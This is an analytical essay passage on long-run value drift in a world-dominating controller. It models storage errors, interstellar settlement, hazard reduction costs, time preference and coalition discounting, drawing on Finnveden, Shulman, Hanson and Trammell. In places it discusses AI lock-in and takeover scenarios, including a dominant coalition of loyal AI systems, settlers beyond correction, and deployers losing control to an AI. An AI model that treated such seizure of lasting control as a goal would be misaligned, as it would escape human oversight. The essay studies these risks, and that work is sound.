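In his exchange with Trammell about storage, Finnveden suggested that random errors might weaken a future civilization much as cancer usually makes an animal less fit. The errors might do less to corrupt the civilization's values than to split a coordinated whole into "squabbling factions" that a unified enemy could easily conquer. Most discussions of drift assume instead that a controller stays whole while its aims gradually change. If Finnveden is right, an institution that didn't care about drift would have nearly as much reason to prevent random errors as one that did.

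Finnveden was discussing competition between civilizations. A single controller has no outside enemy, but parts of it could become enemies of each other. Suppose an error leaves half of its officials with a slightly different idea of who may give them orders. Both halves would still want the same cities built and the same diseases cured, but each would see the other as mutineers. They might spend most of their resources fighting, and the founders would lose a great deal even though nobody's ultimate aims had changed.

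The risk of civil war gives controllers a reason to guard against drift even if they otherwise have none. A ruler who wants monuments built only while he still wants them doesn't mind coming to want canals instead, but he does mind a civil war that prevents him from building either. A population that expects its descendants to choose their own values has the same reason to keep the peace among them. Splintering would also complicate the controller's problem by introducing competition between the fragments, which could change which values survive.

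The argument applies only to errors that make the parts disagree. An error that affected every official in the same way, such as a bad argument that persuaded all of them, would leave the controller united and able to pursue the wrong aim efficiently. A government can also stay united without perfect fidelity. A controller indifferent to drift would maintain clear lines of command and reliable records of its orders, but it would have no reason to check whether those orders still served the founders' aims.

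Finnveden and colleagues propose a structure that should reduce both dangers. One central source interprets the values, and every official tries to do what it wants rather than holding its own copy of a complicated set of values. Supervisors can then check separately whether an official knows what the centre would say and whether it wants to comply. An official in an unfamiliar situation asks for guidance, and where the values themselves are unclear, a ruling from the centre keeps everyone coordinated. Corrupting the centre would corrupt the whole system, so they suggest having several interpreters that must settle their disagreements before anyone acts on the result. The system depends on communication, though, and at interstellar distances an answer takes years to arrive.

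### Would settlers carry the values with them?

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-In*, argued in 2012 that a civilization can spread through space almost as fast as possible without giving up its values. He imagined the Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with happy lives, competing with the Locusts, who only want to expand. The Eudaimonians can expand just as single-mindedly at first, then start creating happy lives once they have reached the most distant galaxies they can.

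The Eudaimonians only have to carry an instruction to do so. A self-replicating probe already needs an AI system and huge stores of astronomical and technical data, so the extra instructions might enlarge its memory by one part in a billion, and memory may be only a small part of the probe's mass. Shulman supposed that the instructions would slow the probe by one part in a trillion, so the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years. Random events such as meteorite impacts would matter more. The disadvantage would add up if the probes could reach endless space, but the expansion of the universe puts galaxies more than a few billion light-years away out of reach.

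In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) expected selection to decide what settlers are like. In his model, colonies send out "seeds" that settle new star systems and then send out seeds of their own. Suppose a colony launches a thousand seeds and ten survive to found new colonies. Its descendants could launch faster seeds that survive less often and still multiply. Those that do will pull ahead, and this will repeat until, at the leading edge, only one seed in the thousand survives on average. Formally, colonists at the edge maximize x/T, the distance between generations divided by the time between them, provided that each colony leaves at least one successor, and colonists who hold back resources for anything else fall behind.

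Hanson said this requires colonists' values to be diverse or changeable enough, colonies to be free to act on them, and the process to go on long enough for selection to dominate. He also assumed that unsettled systems belong to whoever arrives first. A single controller would start with one set of values, so most of the initial diversity would be missing, and selection would have little to act on until drift produced more. Hanson (2003) made an exception for this case in a mailing list message, writing that nobody can take over evolution in the long run "short of a unified control over the universe". In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the character of the colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

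Shulman and Hanson disagree mainly about whether anything will stop selection, and less about what selection does. The chance of drift depends heavily on how often values are copied. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's model, where short journeys produce many generations, with long-range settlement, which needs only a few. Suppose values have a one in ten million chance of changing each time settlers found a colony. Crossing a billion light-years in hops of a hundred light-years takes ten million generations, so any one line of descent has a 63 per cent chance of at least one change. If probes instead fly directly to distant galaxies and the journey takes three generations, the chance is three in ten million.

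Shulman's case seems stronger for a controller that plans its expansion in advance. He showed that settlers need few resources to carry their values faithfully, and digital error correction should prevent most accidental mutations. But this doesn't guarantee that settlers will still want to follow their instructions after ten billion years of learning, and the controller could do little about it if they didn't. A police ship that leaves later can't catch a settler already travelling near the speed of light, so any safeguards have to travel with the settlers. The controller would also have to stop unauthorized groups from leaving first. *AGI and Lock-In* suggests that this danger would probably end once the controller's own settlers held everything within reach. That gives the controller a reason to expand early, before it has had much time to test the settlers it is sending.

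### Ten billion chances to drift

Even a small risk of drift per system adds up across a galaxy. If a controller has settled ten billion systems and each has a one in a billion chance of drifting per year, about ten drift every year. To have a 99 per cent chance that none drifts in a billion years, the controller would need to cut the annual risk per system by a factor of a trillion, to about one in 10²¹.

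Making a stored record last a trillion times longer is easy. In Finnveden's scheme, each additional site multiplies the record's lifetime by about a thousand, so four more would be enough. Drift through learning and argument has no such multiplier. By the definition of protection effectiveness, k, dividing any hazard by a trillion takes an extra 28/k of all resources. That is about 3 per cent if k is 1,000, but if k is 20 it is more than the controller has.

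Whether a controller needs such a low hazard depends on what the drifted systems do. If each does not interfere with the others, ten drifts a year among ten billion systems is a loss of one part in a billion per year, the same proportion as a single system would lose on average. A controller that values resources in proportion to their quantity would therefore expect to lose no larger a share by settling ten billion systems than by settling one. It would exchange a small chance of losing everything for near certainty of losing a little. About 0.1 per cent of the systems would have drifted after a million years, but 63 per cent would have drifted after a billion.

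Drift is a much bigger problem if it can spread. A drifted system might persuade its neighbours, conquer them, or send out settlers of its own. The outcome then depends on how many others each drifted system corrupts, on average, before loyal neighbours correct it. If the average is one half, each original drift leads to two drifted systems in total (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), so ten original drifts a year lead to twenty. If correcting each takes a century, about 2,000 systems are in a drifted state at any time, or one in five million. But if the average is more than one, the number can keep growing until there are no systems left to corrupt. Unless a controller can keep the average well below one, it needs the hazard per system to fall as it expands, because more systems mean more chances of starting an outbreak that nobody can stop.

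Correction would have to come from neighbouring star systems, which are typically a few light-years apart, because a message from the centre of the Milky Way takes tens of thousands of years to reach its outer stars. It might also require force, since a drifted system might resist. If systems are easy to defend, neighbours can't correct a drifted one, though it can't conquer them either. Ease of attack would let them correct it but would also leave them open to attack from it. A controller would prefer that several loyal systems together could defeat a single system, but that no system could defeat another alone. It may not get to choose, because the balance between attack and defence depends on physics and on technology that nobody has yet.

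### Meeting again after a billion years

*AGI and Lock-In* proposes that every expedition carry the same perfectly preserved values, so that settlements too far apart to communicate can each stay true to those values on their own. When two separated civilizations meet again, they would settle any differences in procedures and rules of thumb that have developed, using an algorithm that both have kept unchanged since they parted.

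The algorithm should work well for differences between loyal civilizations. If one measures happiness by brain activity and the other by asking people, the algorithm might have them pool their evidence and vote. But the voting rule would affect what each did beforehand. If every mind had one vote, a civilization that expected a meeting and was confident in its own reading of the values would have reason to make as many copies of its members as it could. If votes depended on territory, it would have reason to seize more stars. The founders could forbid such preparations, but they would have to anticipate them and define them clearly enough for the ban to hold for a billion years.

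The remedy is much weaker against drift, because a civilization that no longer holds the old values may have no reason to obey the old algorithm. It could also follow the rules sincerely and conclude that the other side had drifted. Like the two courts that interpret the same constitution in opposite ways, the two sides could read the same rules differently, since they might have spent a billion years developing different concepts. Storing fresh copies of the founders' minds in both places would give the two sides a common judge, but each would still have to explain its history to that judge.

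Colonies with identical values also share the same weaknesses. A bad argument that can mislead the founders' design may mislead colonies that have never been in contact, and when they meet they will take their agreement as evidence that the argument is sound. Giving colonies different designs would make this less likely, but it would also create more disagreements for the algorithm to settle.

Finnveden and colleagues cite a prediction that, about 150 billion years from now, the expansion of space will make it impossible to travel beyond the nearest few dozen galaxies. Most settlements would then never meet, and neither drift nor correction could spread between distant groups of galaxies. A controller that only wanted to outlive the Earth could avoid most of these difficulties by staying in a few solar systems, close enough for messages to take a few years. To settle distant galaxies, it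 would have to make its settlers trustworthy before they leave, because it could never correct many of them later.

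## How much risk of drift a rich controller would accept

A controller that lets its officials learn, or sends settlers beyond its reach, runs some risk of drift no matter how much it spends. The storage offer that Trammell described in the comments on *AGI and Lock-In* raises the question of how much risk is worth running. The model below uses mostly invented numbers, so it is useful mainly for showing what the answer depends on.

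### The storage offer

Suppose the controller's values are proportional to its resources, so that ten times the storage gives it ten times the value while the offer lasts. Let the total value it expects from staying protected be 1. The near-term share, φ, falls before the offer ends, and the remaining 1 − φ comes later. If it accepts the offer, the near-term part grows to 10φ. The later part is worth (1 − φ)(1 − p(1 − q)) on average, where p is the chance of a later drift and 1 − q is the share of value that a drift destroys. The controller should accept if

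10φ + (1 − φ)(1 − p(1 − q)) > 1,

which simplifies to

p < 9φ / ((1 − φ)(1 − q)).

If a drift would destroy everything (q = 0), this gives the following limits:

| Near-term share (φ) | Largest drift risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| One in a million | Nine in a million |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 47% |
| 10% or more | Any risk |

In the last row, ten times the near-term value at least equals the total value of the protected plan, so the controller should accept even if it is certain to drift afterwards.

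Whether a rich controller should accept a small risk of drift therefore depends on when it holds its resources. Suppose two controllers each own one solar system and get an offer lasting a million years. The first will keep the same resources for a billion years. Its near-term share is 0.1 per cent, so it should accept a drift risk of up to 0.9 per cent. The second will go on to hold ten billion systems for a billion years. Its near-term share is only one in ten trillion, so it has far more to lose and should refuse any risk above about one in a trillion.

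This supports Finnveden's view that a controller with insatiable values would refuse, provided that most of its resources come later. But a controller confined to one system should accept any risk if the offer lasts a hundred million of its billion years. The acceptable risk also falls if the gain is smaller. If dropping the precautions only doubled the controller's storage, as it might with efficient error-correcting codes, the 9 in the formula would become a 1, and a near-term share of 10 per cent would justify a risk of only 11 per cent.

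The formula assumes that the controller uses up the benefit of the extra storage before the offer ends. But the controller might use the storage for research that helps it settle space faster. If this eventually gave the second controller 0.1 per cent more resources, it would gain 0.1 per cent of nearly everything it cares about, and should accept a drift risk of up to about 0.1 per cent, roughly a billion times its previous limit. So for a controller with a vast future, the best reason to accept is the storage's long-term benefit.

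### A small risk, repeated

The p in the formula is the total chance of drift, which can be very different from the chance per century. A controller that accepts a drift risk of one in a million per century should expect ten drifts over a billion years, and its chance of avoiding them all is e⁻¹⁰, or 0.0045 per cent. If it instead accepted a 1 per cent risk in the first century and halved the risk every century afterwards, it would have a 98 per cent chance of never drifting, even though its risk in the first century would be ten thousand times as high.

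*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives a general condition for avoiding extinction in the long run. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e⁻ˣ, where x is the sum of the hazards over all time, so long-run survival is possible only if x is finite. A constant hazard, however low, makes x infinite. The same condition applies to value drift that leaves nothing of value, since this is equivalent to extinction by the controller's standards.

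Even a risk that falls over time can be too high if it falls too slowly, as with the AI whose nth modification carried 1/n of the first one's risk. But if the risk is 1 per cent in the first century and 1/n² of that in the nth century, the total never exceeds about 1.6 per cent.

A controller therefore needs to keep becoming more stable, but it doesn't need near-perfect stability at the start. *AGI and Lock-In* suggests that a dominant actor could first invest enough to expect a few decades of stability, then use those decades to extend its expected lifespan to a few hundred years, and so on. This would spread out the cost and give the actor time to learn how to build more stable AI systems. It could also postpone the choice of exactly which values to preserve.

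The first steps toward stability might be worth taking even for rulers who only wanted to keep power, or even survive, for a normal lifetime. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI could speed up technological change and shifts of power so much that human rulers would face a lot of turmoil in a single year. To withstand it, they might have to enforce international agreements centrally and reorganize their governments so that they could continually vet essential AI systems. Many of the resources needed for this are largely fixed, whatever level of stability the rulers want. Once these measures were in place, increasing stability by a few more orders of magnitude might take few extra resources, though other factors could make each further increase require more.

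If each increase in protection does continue to take few extra resources, the controller can stop increasing it quite soon. Suppose protection effectiveness, k, is 1,000. Halving the hazard then takes an extra 0.07 per cent of resources. After forty halvings, one per century, the controller would be using an extra 2.8 per cent of its resources, and its hazard would be about one in 100 trillion per century. Staying at that level for the rest of the billion years would add less than one in ten million to the total risk.

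Waiting to start the halving plan would be much worse. Half of the plan's 2 per cent total risk comes in the first century. If the controller spent ten centuries at a risk of 1 per cent per century before starting the plan, the total would be about 11 per cent.

Growing wealth can also make a society safer over time. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation, the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent today. It rises for about 25 years and then falls, because a richer society gives up more consumption for safety. The simulated chance of avoiding catastrophe from now on is about 65 per cent. These results assume that the benefit of consumption levels off as people get richer.

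### The best level of spending

To find how far a controller should reduce its hazard, suppose its resources are steady and it spends a share s of them on protection. This lowers the hazard from h₀ per year to h = h₀e⁻ᵏˢ. Now suppose it considers raising the share by a small amount Δ.

The extra spending costs a share εΔ of each year's value, where ε is the resource elasticity. It also lowers the hazard by kΔh. A drift destroys a share 1 − q of the future, and to a controller with pure time preference ρ the whole future is worth about 1/ρ years at the present level. The yearly benefit is therefore kΔh(1 − q)/ρ. Spending is at its best level when the cost and the benefit are equal, which gives the tolerated hazard:

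h* ≈ ρε / (k(1 − q)).

This approximation works when h is far below ρ and protection uses only a small share of the controller's resources. For example, with proportional values, q = 0, k = 1,000 and a time preference of 1 per cent a year, the controller should tolerate a hazard of one in 100,000 per year. If its unprotected hazard were 1 per cent a year, reducing it to that level would take about 0.7 per cent of its resources. Reducing the hazard by another factor of ten would lower the controller's expected value by 0.23 per cent because of the extra resources used, while the lower risk would raise it by only 0.09 per cent.

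Trammell and Aschenbrenner get a result with the same structure from a more detailed model, in which advancing technology makes the world more dangerous. If the value of consumption has no upper limit, their planner eventually settles on a constant hazard. This hazard is higher if the planner is less patient or gets more from extra consumption, and lower if safety measures are more effective. But a constant hazard makes catastrophe eventually certain. A controller that tolerates a one in 100,000 chance of drift per year is more likely than not to have drifted after 70,000 years.

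With no time preference, the formula gives a tolerated hazard of zero, because it treats the future as infinitely valuable. A patient controller needs a different calculation. Suppose it has proportional values, a drift would destroy everything, and its future will end after T years whatever it does. The chance of a drift during that time is about hT if this is small. On average the drift happens halfway through and destroys half of the total value, so the expected loss is hT/2 of that total. Spending an extra share Δ costs Δ of the total and reduces the expected loss by kΔ × hT/2. These are equal when

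hT = 2/k.

A patient controller should therefore accept a total risk of about 2/k over its whole future, but not the same risk again every century. For k = 1,000 the total is 0.2 per cent, whether the future lasts a million years or a trillion, so a longer future requires a lower yearly hazard. If the hazard without protection is 1 per cent a year, the controller should spend about 1.5 per cent of its resources on protection for a future of a million years, 2.2 per cent for a billion and 2.9 per cent for a trillion.

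The 2/k result assumes that the controller spends the same share of its resources on precautions throughout, which isn't quite the best policy. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard worth tolerating rises as the value of the remaining future falls. The controller should therefore gradually relax its precautions as it nears the end of its billion years, when it has little left to protect. Its total chance of drift then rises to about 2.4 per cent for k = 1,000, but around four-fifths of this comes in the last 1 per cent of the time. The simpler policy is nearly as good, because the expected loss of value is about 0.1 per cent under either policy and relaxing precautions saves only about 0.03 per cent of resources.

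Expected growth has a larger effect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the prospect of faster growth leads their planner to spend more on safety before the growth arrives, because there is more to lose. The same applies to the controller that owns one system now and expects to own ten billion for a billion years. This year's resources are only one part in 10¹⁹ of its expected total, so with k = 1,000 it should tolerate a hazard of about one in 10²² this year. Under the spending formula, achieving this would take only 4.6 per cent of its present resources. That seems too low, because the formula assumes that every further reduction in the hazard is as easy to achieve as the first.

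### If protection is weak or gets more expensive

For a patient controller with steady resources, proportional values and an unprotected hazard of 1 per cent a year, the best policy over a billion years depends heavily on k. The figures below come from solving the model without the small-spending approximation, and again cover only drifts that destroy everything.

| Protection effectiveness (k) | Share of resources spent | Chance of drift in a billion years |
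|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | Almost certain |
| 20 | 83% | 48% |
| 50 | 38% | 6% |
| 100 | 20% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 1.4 million | 0.002% | One in 700,000 |

The last row uses the value of k from the earlier storage example, for losing every copy of a few crucial files. In that case the controller can almost ignore the trade-off. With k = 20, it would have to give up most of its wealth for about an even chance of keeping its values. With k = 10, it would spend even more and still expect to drift after about 800,000 years. That is a much worse bargain than in the other rows, but without protection it would expect its values to last only a century.

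The weak cases break a well-known rule about security spending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Gordon and Loeb's (2002) finding that, under broad assumptions, the best spending on information security never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss it protects against. A controller with k = 20 would lose almost everything without protection, so the rule would limit its spending to about 37 per cent of its resources, but its best spending is 83 per cent.

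The rule fails here because it assumes that each extra unit of spending reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before. Over a billion years, the opposite is true at first. Cutting a yearly hazard from 1 per cent to one in a million still leaves drift almost certain, and most of the benefit comes only when the expected number of drifts falls to around one. A controller that spends a moderate amount may therefore give up real wealth and still be almost certain to drift.

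The 2/k result also requires k to stay the same as the hazard falls. Suppose the first tenfold reduction in the hazard takes 0.23 per cent of resources, as it does when k is 1,000, but each further one takes twice as much as the last. The best policy is then to use nearly 40 per cent of resources and accept about a one-in-three chance of drift over the billion years. If k stayed at 1,000, the best policy would be to use 2.2 per cent and accept a 0.2 per cent chance. The first reduction takes the same share of resources in both cases, so a controller could find out only later which case it was in.

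Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a more pessimistic relationship between consumption and hazard. In their main simulation, halving the share of resources left for consumption divides the hazard by four, so approaching perfect safety means giving up almost all consumption. Their economy can sustain this because it keeps growing. If the patient controller with steady resources faced the same relationship, it would do best to give up 99.96 per cent of its resources and still accept a 72 per cent chance of drift. That is worse than the loss of 99 per cent of the universe's potential value that Wei Dai supposes.

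Which of these relationships holds therefore matters much more than the exact value of k. The exponential one is well supported for random hardware errors, as the storage calculations showed, but nobody has shown that it holds for drift through learning or argument. A patient controller may be able to reach the very low total risk it wants only for the kinds of drift that are easiest to prevent.

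### Risks that money cannot lower

Some risk may remain however much the controller spends. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models the risk of human extinction from AI this way. Part of the risk falls exponentially with spending, and the rest stays constant. In his main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction after ten years, and unlimited spending could halve that. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of national income each year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best policy would be to spend 5.9 per cent and accept a risk of 0.93 per cent.

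If less risk than that can be removed, it can be best to spend nothing. Jones finds that this is so when the safety gained from the first unit of spending is worth less than the consumption given up, as in his main case if only a tenth of the risk is removable. Zero spending was also best in about a third of the 10 million simulations in which he varied his assumptions at random. However, he counted only the value of people's own remaining lives, and even a modest concern for one future generation reduced that share to 15 per cent.

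A floor on the drift hazard would affect a patient controller differently. If an unavoidable event ruins every copy of its values once every ten million years on average, as in the earlier storage example, its future is worth about ten million years at the present level, however much longer the universe lasts. The floor has the same effect in the formula as a time preference of one in ten million per year. With k = 1,000, the controller should reduce the removable hazard to about one in ten billion per year, which takes 1.8 per cent of its resources. Without a floor, it would spend 2.2 per cent over a billion years.

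The controller would therefore spend almost as much as before, but its chance of keeping its values for the full billion years would fall from 99.8 per cent to effectively zero. Jones's planner cuts spending much more sharply because raising the floor in his model shrinks the risk that spending can remove. Here, raising the floor leaves the removable risk unchanged and only shortens the future that the spending protects.

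Floors could come from sources of drift that nobody has thought of, which Finnveden and colleagues admit they can't exclude. A more powerful alien civilization might also overthrow the controller, but this threat is more like a date at which the future might end than a constant yearly hazard. *AGI and Lock-In* cites modelling which suggests that we won't see such a civilization for billions of years, even on assumptions favourable to aliens. Since the 2/k result is the same for any T, the date would make little difference to the total risk of drift that a patient controller accepts before then.

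The controller may also misestimate its removable hazards. If k is high, it can guard against such an error with few extra resources. Suppose the true hazard is equally likely to be ten times the controller's estimate or a tenth of it. The average is then about five times the estimate, and offsetting this takes another 0.16 per cent of resources when k is 1,000. Checking the estimate is much harder. The target for a billion-year future is a hazard of two in a trillion per year. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the hazard is below this, the controller would have to watch a single system go 1.5 trillion years without drifting. Ten billion systems could provide that much experience in 150 years, but only if they drifted independently of each other.

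A known floor would make the storage offer far more attractive. If a floor means that the controller that stays in one solar system will last only ten million years on average, about 9.5 per cent of its expected value comes during the million years of the offer. To get ten times the storage for that period, it should accept a drift risk of up to 95 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent without a floor.

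If the controller thinks that a floor of this size and no floor are equally likely, its limit is 1.7 per cent, much closer to the second figure. Nearly all of its expected value comes from the possibility that it can last the whole billion years, so it should plan mainly for that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model supports similar reasoning about extinction. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is inevitable however fast technology develops, so speed can affect the chance of long-run survival only if safety is achievable. A patient controller would need to be very confident that its values were doomed before it stopped protecting them.

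## How time preference changes the answer

Pure time preference shortens the future that a controller considers worth protecting. An unavoidable disaster would do the same, but here the cause is the controller's own values. An impatient controller might last for a billion years without caring about most of them.

### Other reasons to discount

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. A controller need not agree, but like Ramsey, it should separate pure time preference from other reasons to give later resources less weight.

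People who expect to be richer next year may prefer an extra pound now, even if they care equally about both years, because it will benefit them less when they are richer. This reason doesn't apply to a controller with proportional values, which gains as much from its billionth solar system as from its first.

The risk of losing everything is another reason to discount the future. Ramsey left out the wars and earthquakes that might destroy a nation's savings, and he doubted that a very low interest rate could represent them, because they destroy the principal as well as the interest. A controller can spend resources to reduce such risks, but doing so does not change its time preference. It also must not raise its discount rate to allow for drift and then subtract the expected loss from drift as well, because that would count drift twice.

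In deriving his rule for how much a nation should save, Ramsey also assumed that the community would always have the same motives, so no later generation would selfishly consume the savings. In effect, he assumed no value drift.

### What different rates imply

Under the earlier spending formula, the tolerated hazard is proportional to ρ. The table below assumes steady resources, proportional values, k = 1,000, an unprotected hazard of 1 per cent a year and drifts that destroy everything. The last column gives the largest later risk of drift that the controller should accept in return for ten times the storage for 1,000 years.

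| Time preference per year (ρ) | Tolerated hazard per year | Resources spent | Chance of keeping values for a million years | Storage offer: largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.7% | 0.0045% | Any |
| 0.1% | 1 in a million | 0.9% | 37% | Any |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10 million | 1.2% | 90% | 95% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1.6% | 99.9% | 0.9% |

Under these assumptions, the controller's values last about k times as long as its concern for the future. In Ramsey's example of discounting, an enjoyment counts half as much if it comes a century later. A controller that discounted at that rate would have an even chance of keeping its values for 100,000 years.

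Lowering the rate of time preference from 1 per cent to one in a million makes the tolerated hazard 10,000 times lower but takes only another 0.9 per cent of resources. The impatient controller could therefore keep its values for a million years by giving up about 0.8 per cent of its expected value, but it declines because the extra safety is worth almost nothing to it.

If protection is less effective, patience affects spending much more. With k = 20, a controller with a 1 per cent rate should spend about 14 per cent of its resources and expect to drift after some 1,600 years. A controller with no time preference and a billion-year future should spend 83 per cent, as calculated earlier.

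At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the controller should clearly accept the storage offer, because 99.995 per cent of the value comes before the offer ends. This holds even if the controller is certain to drift afterwards and the drift does active harm, unless the later future would be about 200,000 times as bad as the protected one would have been good. If resources stay steady, any rate above roughly 0.01 per cent a year justifies accepting a certain but harmless loss of the later future.

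### Settling space does not rescue the far future

Discounting eventually outweighs the growth in resources that a controller gains by settling space. If its settlers spread in all directions at a constant speed, the volume they have reached grows with the cube of time. The discounted value of year t is then proportional to t³e⁻ᵖᵗ, where p is the annual rate of time preference. The average date of this value is 4/p years away, or 400 years at a rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, about 1 per cent of the value comes after the first 1,000 years, and 0.0003 per cent after the first 2,000.

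The impatient controller should therefore still accept the storage offer at any risk of drift. Settlement makes more difference at a time preference of 0.1 per cent a year, where the average date is 4,000 years away. Only 1.9 per cent of the value comes during the offer, so the controller should refuse the offer if the drift risk is above 17 per cent.

At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the far future would remain important only if value kept growing by about 1 per cent a year. Over 10,000 years, that growth would multiply value by around 10⁴³, whereas the Milky Way has only a few hundred billion stars. Better technology could make each star more valuable, but it would have to keep doing so at an extraordinary pace.

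Settlement makes an impatient controller more careful for a few centuries. After 100 years of expansion, the controller with a 1 per cent rate should tolerate a hazard of about one in 1.6 million per year, because it expects to own much more territory soon. After 1,000 years, the tolerated hazard rises to about one in 137,000 per year, because its territory is growing more slowly relative to its size.

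### Would a controller be impatient?

Hayashi (2020) describes an economic argument that the most patient people end up owning everything. As a society accumulates capital, the return on capital falls. A household keeps saving while the return is above its own rate of time preference, and lives off its capital once the return is lower. The most patient household is the last to stop saving, so eventually all the others economically "perish", whatever they earned or owned at the start. Ramsey conjectured that society would divide into two classes like this, and Becker (1980) and Bewley (1982) later confirmed it in formal models.

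If power follows wealth, this suggests that whoever unifies the world will be patient. But the result depends on the same households competing indefinitely. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin add a stream of new people who start with nothing, and find that less patient people can then keep some of the capital. In Andolfatto and Redekop's *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (1998), some people die each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is random. More patient people are richer on average, but they don't end up with everything.

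Selection for patience is also slow. Suppose two factions earn the same return and each consumes a share of its wealth equal to its rate of time preference, as people with logarithmic utility would. A faction with a 1 per cent rate gains on one with a 3 per cent rate by about 2 per cent a year. If they started equal, the more patient faction would be 7.4 times as rich as the other after a century, but only 1.5 times as rich after 20 years. If AGI let one faction take control within a few decades, selection would have little time to work.

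Impatience might even be an advantage in a technology race. People who want their values to shape the distant future have to learn how to control each new AI system before relying on it, while those who care mainly about the next few years can deploy it immediately. Because AI systems are easy to copy, the patient faction could lose much of the economy after even a short delay. If the new systems doubled their owners' resources every year, a faction that was two years behind would have a quarter as much as its rival. With its 2 per cent saving advantage, the patient faction would need about 70 years to catch up.

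But people who rush may lose control of what they deploy. The eventual controller would then be an AI system, and its time preference might be nothing like theirs. Neither the saving argument nor the race argument gives much reason to be confident about how patient a controller would be.

Selection among values largely stops once a single agent is in control. *AGI and Lock-In* argues that the competitive advantages of particular values matter only while coalitions are matched closely enough for those advantages to affect who wins. A new technology is very unlikely to let a previously powerless faction defeat a dominant coalition with plenty of loyal AI systems. An impatient controller could therefore waste its resources without a thriftier rival replacing it. It would keep the time preference it had when it took power, unless that preference drifted or the controller changed its mind.

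The agent might have reason to change its mind if it were unsure which discount rate was right. Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, study a related problem, in which an investor doesn't know what the lasting return on capital will be. They show that the investor's discount rate for the distant future should decline towards the lowest possible rate. Suppose returns of 1 and 5 per cent are equally likely. A benefit 200 years away keeps 13.5 per cent of its value at 1 per cent and 0.0045 per cent at 5 per cent. The average is 6.8 per cent, nearly all of it from the lower rate. Gollier and Weitzman adjust the probabilities for risk, but with logarithmic utility this simple average is correct.

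The same averaging would strongly favor patience in a controller that was unsure of its own values. Suppose it is 99 per cent confident that its annual discount rate should be 1 per cent, but gives a 1 per cent chance to a rate of one in a million. If the present year is equally valuable either way, its future is worth about 10,000 years on average, compared with 100 if it were certain of the higher rate. It should then tolerate a hazard of only about one in 10 million per year, a hundredth of what it would tolerate with that certainty.

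### A controller that always means to protect itself later

All these calculations assume that the controller's discount rate stays constant as it looks further ahead. Ramsey described the problem with a changing rate in 1928. If people discounted the first fifty years at a higher rate than later ones, they would use the lower rate to compare enjoyments in 2000 and 2050. But the people alive in 2000 would use the higher rate, and would want to abandon the plan. Robert Strotz studied this problem in its own right in 1955. A simple model of such discounting, which Phelps and Pollak introduced in 1968 and Laibson used in 1997, gives the present full weight and multiplies the value of everything later by an extra factor, β.

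Suppose β is one-half and the controller is considering a major overhaul of its defenses against drift. The work would reduce one year's value by 10 per cent. Each year of delay would lose another 6 per cent in expected value, because drift might happen first. Doing the work next year would therefore lose 16 per cent in total, but the controller counts this as only 8 per cent today, so it waits. Next year it faces the same choice. If the overhaul would remove a 0.06 per cent annual risk of drift, putting it off for 1,000 years would create a 45 per cent chance of drift from that source.

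A controller that understands this weakness does much better, because it delays the work by at most a year. It will still wait one year if it is sure it will then act. But if it expects to put the work off for two years, the loss is 22 per cent, which counts as 11 per cent today, so it does the work now.

Present bias also matters less for spending that the controller has to repeat every year. The controller gives this year's spending full weight and later benefits half weight, so by the spending formula it tolerates twice the hazard it would without the bias. For a patient controller, this roughly doubles a total risk that may already be tiny.

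The controller could also commit itself. It would be willing to order today that the overhaul take place next year, and it could build an AI system to carry out the order even if its later self wanted another delay. This would work much like an AI-enforced compromise between groups. But the order would also stand if the controller discovered in the meantime that the overhaul was a mistake.

### Coalitions with different time preferences

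A coalition can be present-biased even if none of its members is. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a couple called Constantine and Patience, who make decisions by adding up their utilities. For each day of delay, Constantine multiplies value by 0.5 and Patience by 0.8. They compare 10 units of enjoyment each today with 15 each tomorrow. The totals are 20 and 19.5, so they choose today. If both options are a day further away, the totals become 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait, but they will change their minds when the day comes.

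Jackson and Yariv prove that when members with different discount rates share one stream of consumption, any collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences must be time-inconsistent unless it reflects only one member's preferences. Voting can produce cycles, in which the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When they had laboratory subjects choose on behalf of other people with different discount rates, three-quarters of the subjects showed a present bias and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent. The shared-consumption setting fits protection against drift well, because all members of a coalition that governs as one face the same drift hazard.

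Millner and Heal (*Collective Intertemporal Choice*, 2016) reply that the proof assumes a group evaluates the future in the same way at every date. A group can be consistent if it gives patient members more weight as time passes. In their example, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner divides it equally. Ada is less patient, and ten years later she has spent much more of her share than Bertha has. A planner who again gave the sisters equal weight would have reason to take money from Bertha. A planner who stuck to the original plan would leave Bertha's savings alone, which in effect gives her more weight from then on.

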